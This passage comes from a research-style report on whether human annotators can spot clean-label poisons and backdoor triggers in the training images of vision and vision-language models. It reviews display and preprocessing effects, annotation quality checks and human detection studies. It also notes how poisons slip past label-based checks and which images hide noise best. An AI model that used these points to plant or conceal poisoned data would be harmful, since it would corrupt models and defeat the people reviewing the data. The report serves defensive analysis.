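Zooming in makes fine detail easier to see. At four times the size, the one-pixel stripes appear at about 5 cycles per degree, which is in the range people see best. In principle, even a change of 1 level then becomes visible. But enlarging a display copy can't restore detail that the software removed. Zooming also enlarges the blocks and halos that JPEG compression creates, and a reviewer who sees those all day may assume any faint grain comes from compression.

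These limits were measured in laboratories, with observers watching for regular stripes on a blank background. Changes are harder to see in photographs, where texture hides small differences that would show in a clear sky. Some cheaper screens can physically show only 64 levels of each colour instead of 256, and imitate the levels in between by mixing or flickering. Sunlight on the screen and a low brightness setting reduce contrast further. An annotation company can give its staff good monitors, but a developer who hires crowd workers can't control which screens they use or how far away they sit.

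### The training copy changes too

Developers rarely train a model on the image file as they found it. Many builders of web-scale corpora download pictures from lists of web addresses with img2dataset, an open-source tool. By default it resizes each picture to fit a square of 256 by 256 pixels and saves it as a new JPEG at quality 95. At that setting, JPEG's rounding steps range only from 1 to 12, so compression removes little, but resizing a large photograph averages away most of its finest detail.

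The model's preprocessor, the code that prepares images for the encoder, changes the picture again. The original CLIP preprocessor shrinks the shorter side to the encoder's input size, 224 pixels in many versions, and keeps only the central square. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5, the model that Xu and colleagues poisoned, takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. During pre-training, developers often crop and resize a picture differently each time they use it, so there may be no single training copy.

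Annotation services can also alter images on export. In *Logic of Image Compressing inside Datasets for Object Detection*, a post on the forum of the annotation service Roboflow, Korotkin asked why a 1.5-megabyte photograph had shrunk to 1 megabyte in the exported dataset. In another project, which used the service's automatically generated variants, photographs of that size shrank to 200 to 300 kilobytes. File sizes alone don't show whether the service resized the pictures or compressed them more heavily.

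The reviewer can therefore see either more or less detail than the model receives. Suppose a file is 336 pixels square, the size the encoder takes, and the reviewer sees a thumbnail 128 pixels across. Random pixel changes of 8 levels reach the model at full strength but shrink to about 3 levels in the thumbnail, or less after compression. CVAT's export creates a similar gap, because the training file keeps the fine patterns that compression removed from the annotator's copy.

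The reverse happens with large photographs. A reviewer who zooms into an original 4,000 pixels wide may notice grain of 8 levels. When the preprocessor reduces the picture to 336 pixels, a factor of about 12, random grain falls below 1 level and probably has little effect on the model. Some developers compress or resize training images to clean them in this way. The reviewer's report would still be useful, because someone may have tampered with other files from the same source.

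Shrinking a photograph can also make a broad change easier to see. Averaging removes much of the natural texture in hair, grass or fabric but leaves the broad change at its original strength, so a faint stain hidden by texture in the full photograph may stand out in the small version. Resizing can change how an image looks, which is a reason to show reviewers the picture that the model receives. At 224 or 336 pixels across, that picture is small enough to enlarge several times on an ordinary monitor.

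## What do reviewers notice when their task is about content?

Reviewers may not report a change even when it is visible on the screen. Annotators and quality checkers look at a picture to answer a question about what it shows, and developers judge their work by that answer. Vision experiments suggest that people can answer such questions well while overlooking much else, though what they overlooked in most of those experiments was far easier to see than faint grain.

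### What the quality checks measure

Developers keep annotation accurate by writing instructions, adding test questions with known answers, and comparing several workers' answers. CVAT's *QA & Analytics* documents the last two in detail.

CVAT calls its test questions honeypots. A manager has a random sample of the images labelled with special care, often by experts. The guide suggests using 5 to 15% of the data. CVAT mixes these images into ordinary jobs and compares each annotator's labels with the careful ones. It then calculates a score, such as the share of cars the annotator found, and the manager can set a minimum, for example 90%.

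CVAT reports seven kinds of problem, all in the annotations rather than the image's pixels. An annotation can be missing or extra, have the wrong label, attributes or group, run in the wrong direction (for lines), or be mostly hidden under another annotation.

A poison can therefore end up among the test questions without anyone noticing. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, 50 poisons were enough to corrupt a model trained on about 3,550 images. A random 5% sample of that set, used as test questions, would contain two or three poisons on average. An expert would label them correctly, and annotators who gave the same labels would get full marks.

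An annotator who tried to mark the tampering might even score lower. If they outlined a suspicious patch, CVAT would find no matching outline in the expert's version and could count theirs as an extra annotation. When CVAT rejects a job, it may show the annotator hints about which classes they confused and which labels they missed or overused. An annotator who follows these hints learns to match the experts' annotations.

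In the other method, called consensus, several people annotate the same images independently and CVAT merges their work. Each merged annotation gets a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the annotators agreed. The guide presents this as a way to remove errors and outliers, and suggests reviewers may want to delete low-scoring annotations.

Suppose a project included a tag for images that look tampered with, and one annotator in five applied it to a poisoned image. The tag would score about 0.2 and be among the first removed. Dropping low-scoring tags makes sense for ordinary labels, where a lone dissenter is usually wrong, but a lone annotator who notices faint grain may have had the best monitor. ImageNet's majority votes had the same weakness.

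A clean-label poison is designed to pass all of these checks. For example, a photograph of Joe Biden with a caption about Joe Biden follows the instructions, matches the expert's answer and gets a unanimous vote.

### Recognising a scene at a glance

People can answer many questions about an image's content almost immediately. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996), Thorpe and colleagues flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked participants to respond only if they saw an animal. Electrical activity recorded from the scalp began to differ between pictures with and without an animal about 150 milliseconds after a picture appeared, so the brain had done the necessary visual processing by then.

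*The characteristics and limits of rapid visual categorization* (Fabre-Thorpe, 2011) reviews the experiments that followed. People get about 94% of these pictures right, and they do as well in black and white as in colour. When researchers reduced the contrast to a tenth of the original, people were still right 70% of the time. They did no better than guessing only when about 3% of the contrast remained.

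Fabre-Thorpe argues that these fast answers rely on a coarse, colourless impression of the scene. Colour and fine detail travel along a separate pathway and reach the visual cortex about 20 milliseconds after the coarse information. A longer look adds little if the question is easy. In *Feed-forward visual processing suffices for coarse localization*, accuracy at detecting animals rose sharply as the display time increased from 20 to 100 milliseconds, then levelled off.

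Annotators have much more time than this. In a second and a half, the eye can rest on about six spots, which is enough for fine detail to reach the brain. The experiments therefore show that annotators usually have their answer before they need fine detail, not that they can't see a poison's grain.

The contrast tests also show that people can recognise the content of pictures far more degraded than a typical poisoned image. Even if annotators label nearly every image correctly, the developer therefore learns very little about whether the images looked normal.

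Harder questions make people look more closely. Fabre-Thorpe reports that people take longer to recognise a dog as a dog than as an animal. A worker deciding whether a cat is Burmese has to study its coat and face, so is more likely to notice a strange texture there, though perhaps not on the sofa behind the cat.

### Missing the unexpected

People can also look straight at something and fail to notice it. *Normal blindness* (Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, 2022) reviews these failures, including an experiment in which viewers count how often a team passes a ball. Partway through, someone in a gorilla suit walks into the game and thumps their chest. About half of the viewers don't report the gorilla. Psychologists call it inattentional blindness when people miss something plainly visible, and usually unexpected, while attending to something else.

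Experts are susceptible too. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of the medical research, found five papers that tested for it in radiology. In the best known, published in 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for lung nodules, small growths that can be cancerous. A chest scan is a stack of images, called slices, that the radiologist scrolls through. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla that faded in and out over several slices. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule.

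Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla, and an eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. When the researchers later showed them a still image and asked about it, all 24 could see the gorilla.

Wolfe and colleagues attribute such misses to how people search. During a single fixation, people can fully identify only some of the items in view, and they choose which ones to examine partly by the target's features. A radiologist looking for small, white, round nodules is drawn to small white things and away from a dark gorilla.

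Broad targets are also harder to find than specific ones. Wolfe and colleagues describe experiments in which people searched arrays of photographs for particular objects, such as one shoe, and for anything in a broad category, such as any animal. People missed many more of the broad targets, especially when they had to look for both types at once. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that people need more evidence to recognise a broad target and often move on before they have enough. A reviewer looking for "anything odd about this picture" would have an even broader target.

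These results apply to dataset review only if people can see the changes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *Hide and Seek* that people could see the changes made by most of the 20 attacks they tested. A person can miss a gorilla by attending elsewhere because it occupies only one place. A poison that adds grain can cover the whole picture, including the dog that the annotator is examining. But grain, unlike a gorilla, has no recognisable shape and looks like ordinary camera noise.

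The tasks also differ. Searching a chest scan for nodules takes a lot of concentration, whereas deciding whether a picture shows a dog takes very little. An annotator may therefore have attention to spare, so we can't infer from the radiology study that 83% of annotators would miss a visible poison. The study does show that someone skilled, careful and looking in the right place can still fail to report an obvious anomaly unrelated to their task.

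### Missing rare targets

Reviewers who know what they are looking for miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for a target that was present in either 50% or 1% of the displays. People missed 7% of the targets at 50% prevalence and 30% at 1%. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in searches of baggage scans, mammograms, skin lesions and driving scenes.

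*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. Rarity had a large effect on the criterion, which is how much evidence people want before they report a target, and people became much readier to say that nothing was there. It had no reliable effect on sensitivity, which is how well people can tell targets from other things.

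A simple model shows how a change in the criterion produces more misses. Suppose that how suspicious each picture looks to the reviewer can be expressed as a number. Ordinary pictures average 0 and targets average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what happens to 1,000 pictures, 10 of them targets, when the reviewer reports every picture that scores above the criterion.

| Reviewer reports a picture above | Share of targets missed | Share of ordinary pictures reported | Targets missed | Ordinary pictures reported | Total errors |
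|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% | 0.7 | 66 | 67 |
| 2.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 3.1 | 6 | 9 |

Raising the level from 1.5 to 2.5 reduces the total number of errors from about 67 to 9, which is sensible when all errors are equally harmful, but the reviewer then misses nearly a third of the targets. If a missed poison does far more harm than a false alarm, the developer would prefer the lower level, but a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible will drift towards the higher one.

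Expertise offers little protection against the low-prevalence effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists and airport screeners among the people affected. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, because small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers mainly publish their striking results.

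The effect may be worse at the prevalences that matter for poisoning. Xu and colleagues' attack succeeded more often than not with about 30 poisons, under 1% of the set, but most of the experiments Caruso and colleagues analysed used prevalences of 2 to 5%. A separate study of much rarer targets used data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players caught 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some very rare items may also have been harder to recognise because players had hardly ever seen them, and the same would be true of poisons.

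### Does the effect need feedback?

In many of these experiments, participants learn after each answer whether it was right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift in studies with feedback than in studies without it. Someone looking for poisons would get no such feedback, because nobody knows which images are poisoned.

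The experiment closest to annotation work suggests that the effect of rarity depends on feedback. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) recruited 803 users of DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images and compete for cash prizes. They judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, in sets of 80 images. Melanomas made up either half or a fifth of each set, and users received feedback either after every image or not at all. With feedback, users missed more melanomas when melanomas were rarer, but rarity made no significant difference without it. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports a similar pattern for experts and novices looking for abnormal blood cells.

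Other evidence shows that people miss rare targets even without feedback. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from 60 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person searched 1,420 displays for a T of a particular colour among L shapes. The T appeared in half of the displays for one group and in 10% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else.

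Nobody received feedback, yet the second group missed more targets. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. The researchers measured it through participants' own reports, which may not be accurate. But the setting resembles annotation more than a hospital does, because paid online workers looked through a long series of similar displays in which hardly anything happened.

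The two experiments differ in ways that might explain the conflict. The app's users looked at one lesion at a time, in short sets, and even at the lower prevalence a fifth of the lesions were targets. The Prolific participants searched displays of 16 letters in much longer sessions, and their targets were rarer. An auditor examining thousands of images for tampering would work in conditions more like theirs.

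*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. A poison with strong, obvious grain might also be as easy to spot when rare as when common, at least for a reviewer who knew what to look for.

The low-prevalence effect concerns people who are searching for something rare. It doesn't apply to poisons for most annotators, because they aren't searching for poisons. A crowd worker might be picking out whippets, for example. The effect may well apply to quality checkers searching for wrong labels, which are usually rare too.

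### How well people catch wrong labels

Audits of well-known datasets have found content errors that remained after ordinary review. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined the test sets of ten popular datasets. Software using a method called confident learning first flagged examples where a trained model confidently predicted a different label from the one in the dataset. People then checked the flagged examples. By this estimate, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average across the datasets. The true figure could be higher, because nobody checked the examples that the software hadn't flagged.

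The researchers who used these test sets had reason to care about their accuracy, and many of the errors would have been obvious to anyone who compared the image with its label. The errors remained because people rarely check labels one image at a time. Once software flagged a label as suspect, people could usually tell whether it was wrong.

The results of reviewing ImageNet's labels have depended heavily on the question reviewers were asked. People who were asked whether the labels were correct approved 99.7% of the images, but when Tsipras and colleagues asked workers to pick the main object, most workers disagreed with the label for 6.5% of the images. The two figures come from different samples, and a second prominent object doesn't always make a label wrong. Still, a person shown a picture of a desk with a computer on it will probably accept the label "desk", even though they may well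 have answered "computer" if asked to name the main object.

Checkers miss many content errors even when they are looking for them, as Rädsch and colleagues found with surgical images and Manzini and colleagues found with disaster damage. In both cases, the pictures contained evidence of the errors and the checkers were looking for the right kind of problem. They would probably do no better at finding fainter faults that they weren't looking for.

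Label audits may also lead people to keep a poisoned image that software has flagged. Suppose an auditor runs confident learning on a set of labelled portraits that includes the altered photograph of Biden. If the auditor's model is vulnerable to the same pixel changes, it may confidently predict "Trump", and the software would then flag the image because it is labelled "Biden". A person who checks only the label would see Biden, conclude that the software had made a mistake and keep the image. The disagreement between the model and the reviewer would have been a useful warning, but under this procedure it is dismissed as a false alarm.

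### Reports of damaged or strange files

Annotators and reviewers sometimes object to the picture itself. If a file won't open, or is too blurred to tell a whippet from a greyhound, the annotator can't answer the question and has a practical reason to report it. CVAT's free-text comments allow such complaints, and Recht and colleagues rejected some pictures from their ImageNet test set for these reasons.

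Whether such reports would catch poisons depends partly on how often people make them, and published figures are hard to find. CVAT's guide lists eight uses for its analytics, such as measuring working time, annotation speed and the number of objects with a given label. The list doesn't include counting complaints about image quality, though a team could count its reviewers' comments itself.

A report also needs someone to act on it. CVAT lets managers exclude "bad" images from the honeypots, but this only stops CVAT from using them to score annotators. Someone still has to decide whether those images belong in the dataset and whether other files from the same sources need checking.

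People are most likely to report faults that get in the way of their work. Heavy blur can make a dog hard to recognise, but faint grain doesn't. Photographs from the web are also full of harmless flaws, such as camera noise, compression blocks, filters and watermarks. An annotator who reported every grainy picture would lose time, and possibly pay, and the few reports about poisoned images would be hard to find among the rest.

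A person who reviews many images from the same source may be more likely to notice poisoned ones. A texture that passes for camera noise in one photograph could look suspicious by the fortieth, particularly if the photographs supposedly came from different cameras. The poisoned images would have to share a visible texture, and the reviewer would have to see them close enough together to make the connection. Shuffling images among many workers, as is common in crowdsourcing, makes this less likely.

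## Can people see small perturbations when told to look for them?

People who are looking for tampering can often see it in images whose pixel values have changed by up to 8 levels, the limit that both Xu et al. and Jian and Yang set for their poisons. In two studies by researchers who were not promoting an attack, participants spotted about half to four-fifths of images with faint noise of roughly that strength. Researchers who tested their own attacks often reported lower rates, though their tests also differed in many other ways.

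### The University of Kansas study

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, reproducing 20 published attacks, three of them in two versions. Half of the attacks alter pictures given to a finished model. The other half are backdoor attacks, which corrupt a model so that it misbehaves when a picture contains a particular trigger. Only a few of the 20 involve clean-label poisons, but in each case a human inspector has to judge whether a picture looks altered.

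Twelve of the 23 versions add faint noise to the whole picture, with a default budget of 8/255. Five add a small patch, such as a black-and-white square in the corner. The other six change the picture's overall look, for example by applying a colour filter or bending it slightly. The researchers applied all 23 to images from six datasets: ImageNet, CIFAR-10's tiny photographs, a set of German traffic signs and three sets of digits.

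The participants were senior undergraduates and graduate students in computer science at three universities. Over six weeks, they returned 1,526 questionnaires containing 30,369 judgements. Each questionnaire had 20 items and came in one of three forms, which correspond to three situations a defender might be in:

- **With the original.** The student saw an unaltered image next to a second version and said whether the two looked identical. In a tenth of the pairs they were identical. A dataset's owner who has kept clean copies could make this comparison.
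- **With sample clean images.** The student saw three unaltered images from the same dataset, then judged 20 other images one by one as benign or suspicious. A reviewer who knows the dataset but doesn't have the originals is in this position.
- **With no reference.** The student judged 20 images without seeing any clean ones, like someone who has just downloaded an unfamiliar dataset.

| What the student could compare with | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Difference | Median time for 20 items |
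|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original | 75.9% | 5.2% | 70.7 points | 91 s |
| Sample clean images | 62.2% | 12.5% | 49.7 points | 66 s |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% | 44.2 points | Not given |

The students spent about 4.6 seconds on each pair and 3.3 seconds on each single image with samples, roughly twice as long as crowd workers need to say whether a photograph shows a dog. So an inspector told to look for these changes can notice many of them within seconds.

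The averages combine very different detection rates for different attacks. When students had sample images for reference, they flagged 99.1% of the pictures altered by the most conspicuous attack, which adds a square patch, but only 17.8% of those altered by WaNet, which warps the picture. Across all patch attacks, they detected 89.0%. For noise attacks on already trained models, they detected 62.0% when given the original image and 49.4% when given sample images.

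A change that is obvious next to the original can also look unsuspicious on its own. One attack applies a filter like those on Instagram. Students who could compare the filtered picture with the original noticed the difference 98.6% of the time, but students without the original flagged the filtered picture only 33 to 39% of the time, presumably because people see filtered photographs every day.

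### How strong the noise was

Noise was easier to see in the backdoor attacks, where detection rates were 70 to 80%, than in the attacks on finished models. Liu and colleagues explain that a backdoor has to teach the model a lasting association, which weak noise rarely does. One of these attacks uses clean-label poisons, as Xu and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues showed students its poisoned training images and concluded that people can easily detect clean-label poisons, with or without a reference.

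This conclusion may be too broad for newer poisons. The researchers found that this attack changed pixel values by nearly 10 levels on average, while the standard noise attacks with a budget of 8 changed them by about 5 to 8. Jian and Yang's poisons typically changed them by about 5 levels, so by strength alone the standard noise attacks are the better comparison, and students caught about half of those.

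Weaker noise was much harder to see. The CW attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model, altered pixel values by just over 1 level on average. Students comparing its images with the originals reported a difference 23.3% of the time. Some of that 23.3% were probably guesses, since students also reported a difference in 5.2% of identical pairs.

### What happens without a reference

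Liu and colleagues expected students with no reference to do worst, but those students flagged 67.9% of the altered images, compared with 62.2% for students who had samples. The researchers took this as evidence against the view that novices who don't know the dataset easily miss altered images.

Taking away the samples of normal images raised the detection rate by 5.7 percentage points, but it also raised the false-alarm rate by 11.2 points. Students who hadn't seen the samples were more willing to call any image suspicious, altered or clean.

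The model of suspicion scores used earlier for rare targets, in which ordinary pictures average 0, can separate the two effects. The students' rates imply that they called a picture altered when its score passed about 1.15 with samples and 0.7 without. The average score of altered pictures also falls, from about 1.5 with samples to 1.2 without. Students without samples were therefore slightly worse at telling altered images from clean ones, and their higher detection rate came from being readier to call any image altered. The calculation is rough because it pools very different attacks and datasets.

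Most false alarms came from datasets whose clean images look strange. The worst was MNIST-M, which places handwritten digits on patches of colour photographs. Students wrongly flagged 30.3% of its clean images when they had three sample images and 48.8% when they had none. Many students learned from the samples that the odd colours were normal.

The false alarm rate for ImageNet's clean photographs stayed below 5.5% in all three forms of the questionnaire. People already know what photographs look like, so they don't need samples to recognise a normal one. Training sets for vision-language models contain many ordinary photographs, but also charts, screenshots, drawings and scanned documents, where a reviewer may be less sure what is normal.

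### Why detailed photographs hide noise

The students found noise harder to see in ImageNet's photographs than in simpler images. Texture such as grass or fur hides small changes, but they show up as speckle on the flat background of a computer-generated digit. Liu and colleagues cite blue sky and white walls as backgrounds that reveal noise. A poisoned portrait taken against a plain wall would therefore be riskier for the attacker than one taken in a crowd.

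But some of the difference between digits and photographs may be due to magnification. The researchers shrank ImageNet's photographs slightly, to 200 pixels square, and enlarged the small images to four times their original size. If that means four times as wide, one altered pixel in a digit covered a block of 16 pixels on the screen. On the ordinary monitor described earlier, this would lower the finest grain from about 19 cycles per degree to about 5, close to where human vision is most sensitive.

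Similarly, students missed patches more often in ImageNet photographs than in images of traffic signs. Each patch was a tiny square of fixed size, which covers a large part of a traffic sign 32 pixels wide but very little of an ImageNet photograph.

### The failed run on Mechanical Turk

Liu and colleagues had planned to run the whole study on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They began with 200 questionnaires that asked workers to compare images with their originals. They paid $0.50 per questionnaire and accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95% on earlier tasks. To check that workers were paying attention, they added two pairs of identical images and two pairs of completely different images to every questionnaire.

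The answers from Mechanical Turk workers were close to random. Workers answered "different" for about half of the identical pairs and about half of the pairs that had nothing in common. The researchers linked this result to other reports of fraudulent workers and automated accounts on the platform. They stopped using it, citing cost and poor data, and recruited students instead.

A worker who took the students' median of 91 seconds would have earned about $20 an hour, so low pay is not an obvious explanation. The answers also don't show that crowd workers have trouble seeing faint noise, because anyone who looked at the completely different pairs would have got them right. Paying for inspections doesn't guarantee that anyone looks at the images. Only the planted pairs revealed the problem, and a dataset's owner who had just counted completed questionnaires would have believed that people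 had inspected the images.

Other researchers have had better results from paid online workers, or screened them more strictly. *SCOOTER* (2025), a method for running human tests of altered images, requires participants to pass two checks. They must first read five colour-vision images correctly, because including colour-blind participants would make alterations seem harder to see than they are. They then see six pairs and must pick the altered image in at least five. Someone who guesses has about an 11% chance of passing, so the second check removes most inattentive participants. It also removes attentive people who can't see the changes, so the detection rate among those who pass will be higher than in an unscreened workforce.

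### Tests by the designers of attacks

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) introduced the bending attack that the Kansas students found hardest to detect without originals. They tested it on 40 people after explaining how the attack works and what its images look like. Each person judged 50 pictures of traffic signs, with 25 originals and an altered version of each.

Participants correctly rejected 61.4% of the altered signs and wrongly rejected 17.4% of the originals. Someone guessing would reject both equally often, so the participants weren't just guessing. Nguyen and Tran describe the attack as hard to detect even for trained people, and note that the 38.6% of altered signs accepted as genuine is not far from the 50% expected of random guessing. The test supports the claim that bending is harder to see than earlier attacks, which fooled people less than 9% of the time, but not the claim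 that people can't see it.

The Kansas students caught the same attack much less often, flagging between 17.8% and 32.6% of its images depending on the form of the questionnaire. They had to look for any sort of alteration in several kinds of picture, while Nguyen and Tran's participants knew to look for bending. Bending is also easier to spot in traffic signs, because a sign should be a perfect circle or have straight edges. Of the two altered signs that people caught most often, one had a circle that wasn't quite round and the other had a slightly curved edge.

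Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *MEGATRON*, tested whether 50 volunteers aged 20 to 30 could spot clean-label poisons. They first explained the attack and checked that everyone had understood it. They then picked 80 poisoned images at random from four datasets and showed each one beside its clean counterpart. In one task, volunteers rated how similar the two looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and more than half of the poisoned images scored above 4.9. In the other, they chose which of the two was poisoned. For about half of the images, they were right less than 48% of the time, no better than guessing.

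By the same measure, volunteers identified the other half of the images at least 48% of the time, and some of those may have been easy to spot. The changes were also small, typically about 2 levels, judging by the similarity scores Gong and colleagues report. That is close to the typical change made by the CW attack, which the Kansas students also usually missed.

In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told 20 people what backdoor triggers typically look like, then showed them groups of five images, one poisoned and four clean. There were 200 groups from each of three datasets. Participants picked the poisoned image 19.2%, 19.6% and 20.6% of the time in the three datasets, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

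The attack targets developers who enlarge a small dataset with AI-generated pictures, and it plants the poison while the picture is being generated instead of adding noise to a clean photograph. Xiang and colleagues also point out that generated images contain flaws of their own, which make a trigger harder to identify. The result is good evidence that people can't detect this kind of poison by eye, even after a briefing, but it doesn't show that they would miss pixel noise added to a real photograph.

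### Newer tests at the same pixel budget

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports the clearest test of how a perturbation's strength affects its visibility. Redgrave and Czajka were developing a way to make models more resistant to altered images and wanted to know how perturbations within the usual size limits look to people. They recruited 330 participants through Prolific and showed each one 50 bird photographs, each 224 by 224 pixels.

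Participants said whether each of the 50 pictures had been altered. The pictures were ten bird photographs, each shown in its original form and in four altered copies, with changes of up to 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The instructions included one example with changes of up to 8/255 and another with changes of up to 1/255, so participants knew what the noise looked like and how faint it could be.

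Participants almost always missed the changes at 1/255. They caught most of the altered images at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. They weren't simply calling every picture altered, which would have scored well because four-fifths of the pictures were, since they would then have caught the changes at 1/255 too. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that images altered at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks.

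The design probably helped participants, because seeing the same bird five times let them compare the versions from memory, much as if they had the original. Bird photographs also often have a blurred background, where noise stands out.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tests models closer to those that concern us here. Its attack makes already trained vision-language models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini, describe a picture wrongly. In its human test, people flagged 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. At a fixed budget, the rate ranged from about 30% to 84% depending on the attack method. The changes serve a similar purpose to poisoning, because they make a model's image encoder treat one picture like another, but the images are not poisons, since nobody trains a model on them.

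*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested actual poisons in preference data, which is used to train a model that scores pictures. Developers then use the scores to improve an image generator. Each example in the data is a pair of AI-generated pictures, one labelled better than the other. The researchers altered the preferred picture by at most 8/255 and had three annotators judge each of 120 such pairs.

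The annotators first chose the picture they preferred from each pair. They picked the poisoned one 91.67% of the time, which gave it the label the attacker needed. They could also flag anything anomalous, but did so in only 0.83% of cases. The researchers call the study small and its evidence limited, but its main task is closer to real annotation than any of the others.

### Why the results differ so much

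At about the same budget, then, the share of altered images that people flagged runs from under 1% to over 80%.

| Test | Images | What people had to decide | Altered images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Photographs of birds | Has this picture been altered? | Over 80% |
| Liu and colleagues, noise attacks on finished models, with originals | Six datasets | Do these two look identical? | 62.0% |
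| Liu and colleagues, same attacks, with sample images | Six datasets | Is this benign or suspicious? | 49.4% |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | Pictures altered to mislead vision-language models | Does this picture look altered? | 27.4% |
| *The Alignment Illusion* | AI-generated pictures in pairs | Which is better, and is anything anomalous? | 0.83% |

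Part of the explanation is that a budget sets only the maximum strength of the noise. In the Kansas measurements, one attack changed nearly every value by the full 8 levels, for an average of 7.6, while another with the same budget averaged 5.3. The pattern also matters, since coarse blotches are easier to see than fine grain. If a paper reports only "8/255", a dataset's owner therefore can't tell how visible the poisons are.

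Image-similarity scores are somewhat more informative. Liu and colleagues compared 24 of them with the students' answers. For noise attacks alone, most scores ranked the attacks in roughly the same order as the students did, even when the students had no originals. When the researchers included patches and filters, none matched the students' order as closely unless the students had the originals. The scores that Jian and Yang report are thus a reasonable way to compare noise patterns.

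The question reviewers are asked also has a large effect on what they report. Liu and colleagues' task with originals was easier than Gong and colleagues' because people could say that two versions of a picture differed without knowing which was altered, whereas Gong and colleagues' volunteers had to identify the poisoned one. Someone judging a single picture has to decide whether its grain is unusual. An annotator choosing the better of two pictures may notice some grain but see no reason to call it anomalous.

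*Silent Branding Attack* (2025) used a task closer to a developer's decision. Evaluators saw 25 poisoned and 25 original images, one at a time, and decided whether to accept each for training based on its quality, how well it fitted its text and whether it looked manipulated. The poisoned images contained hidden company logos rather than pixel noise, so we can't use the results to judge whether people would notice the poisons discussed here, but other researchers could use the same procedure to test that.

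Some pictures hide noise better than others. Researchers usually sample at random, but an attacker can choose the pictures that hide it best. Jian and Yang, for example, took the source pictures for two of their tasks from a public collection and removed low-quality ones by hand before altering them. A reviewer who looks for poisons among poor-quality pictures could therefore be checking the wrong ones.

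How much people knew about the attack seems to have mattered more to the remaining differences in detection rates than who ran the test. Designers can adjust an attack until they no longer see it, and may leave out a human test that went badly. Liu and colleagues set out to question claims of invisibility, so a high detection rate made their paper more interesting. If these incentives explained the differences, the Kansas students should have caught more of WaNet's images, the only attack tested on both sides. Instead, Nguyen and Tran's participants caught them about two to three times as often.

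### How the tests differ from real review

Nearly all of these participants had been told to look for perturbations, and most worked under conditions that an annotator or quality checker would not have. The table lists the main differences from ordinary review and the likely effect of each on the detection rates reported above.

| | In the tests | In ordinary review | Effect on the reported rates |
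|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Usually to find altered images | To judge labels, boxes or captions | Much too high |
| Knowledge of the attack | Often a briefing or examples | None | Too high |
| Share of altered images | 20 to 90% | Often around 1% or less | Too high |
| Length of the session | Often 20 to 50 items | Hundreds or thousands of images | Too high |
| Reference images | Originals or clean samples in several tests | Rarely any | Too high |
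| Display | Small images, some of them enlarged | Often thumbnails or compressed copies | Usually too high |
| Participants | Mostly students and volunteers | Crowd workers, employees or specialists | Depends on the reviewer |
| Practice | Little or none | Possible for permanent staff | Too low for trained reviewers |
| Tools and time | A few seconds, no follow-up | An auditor can zoom in and investigate | Too low for a careful audit |

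The task probably makes the largest difference, and the result from *The Alignment Illusion* is consistent with this. But that study differs from the others in several ways, so it can't show how much of the drop came from the task alone. A cleaner experiment would give the same poisoned photographs to two groups of annotators and warn only one group.

People miss more targets when targets are rare, so the share of altered images in a study matters. In the Kansas comparison with originals, 18 of the 20 pairs contained an altered image. Xiang and colleagues' participants knew that every group of five contained exactly one poison, so they knew there was always something to find. Someone reviewing a real dataset doesn't know whether a given image has been altered, and usually it hasn't.

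Short sessions also make people seem better at spotting perturbations than they would be during real annotation work. The Kansas students finished in about a minute or a minute and a half, too soon for boredom to have had much effect, while annotators have to pay attention for hours. Xiang and colleagues' test may be an exception, since 600 groups of images is a long session if each participant judged all of them.

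Using students could bias the results in either direction. Computer science students know roughly what an attack on a model is, and some of the Kansas students had studied such attacks. People in their twenties also tend to see fine, faint patterns better than older people. Most annotators would probably do worse, and the workers on Mechanical Turk did. But the students had no experience with the task and faced no consequences for missing an image.

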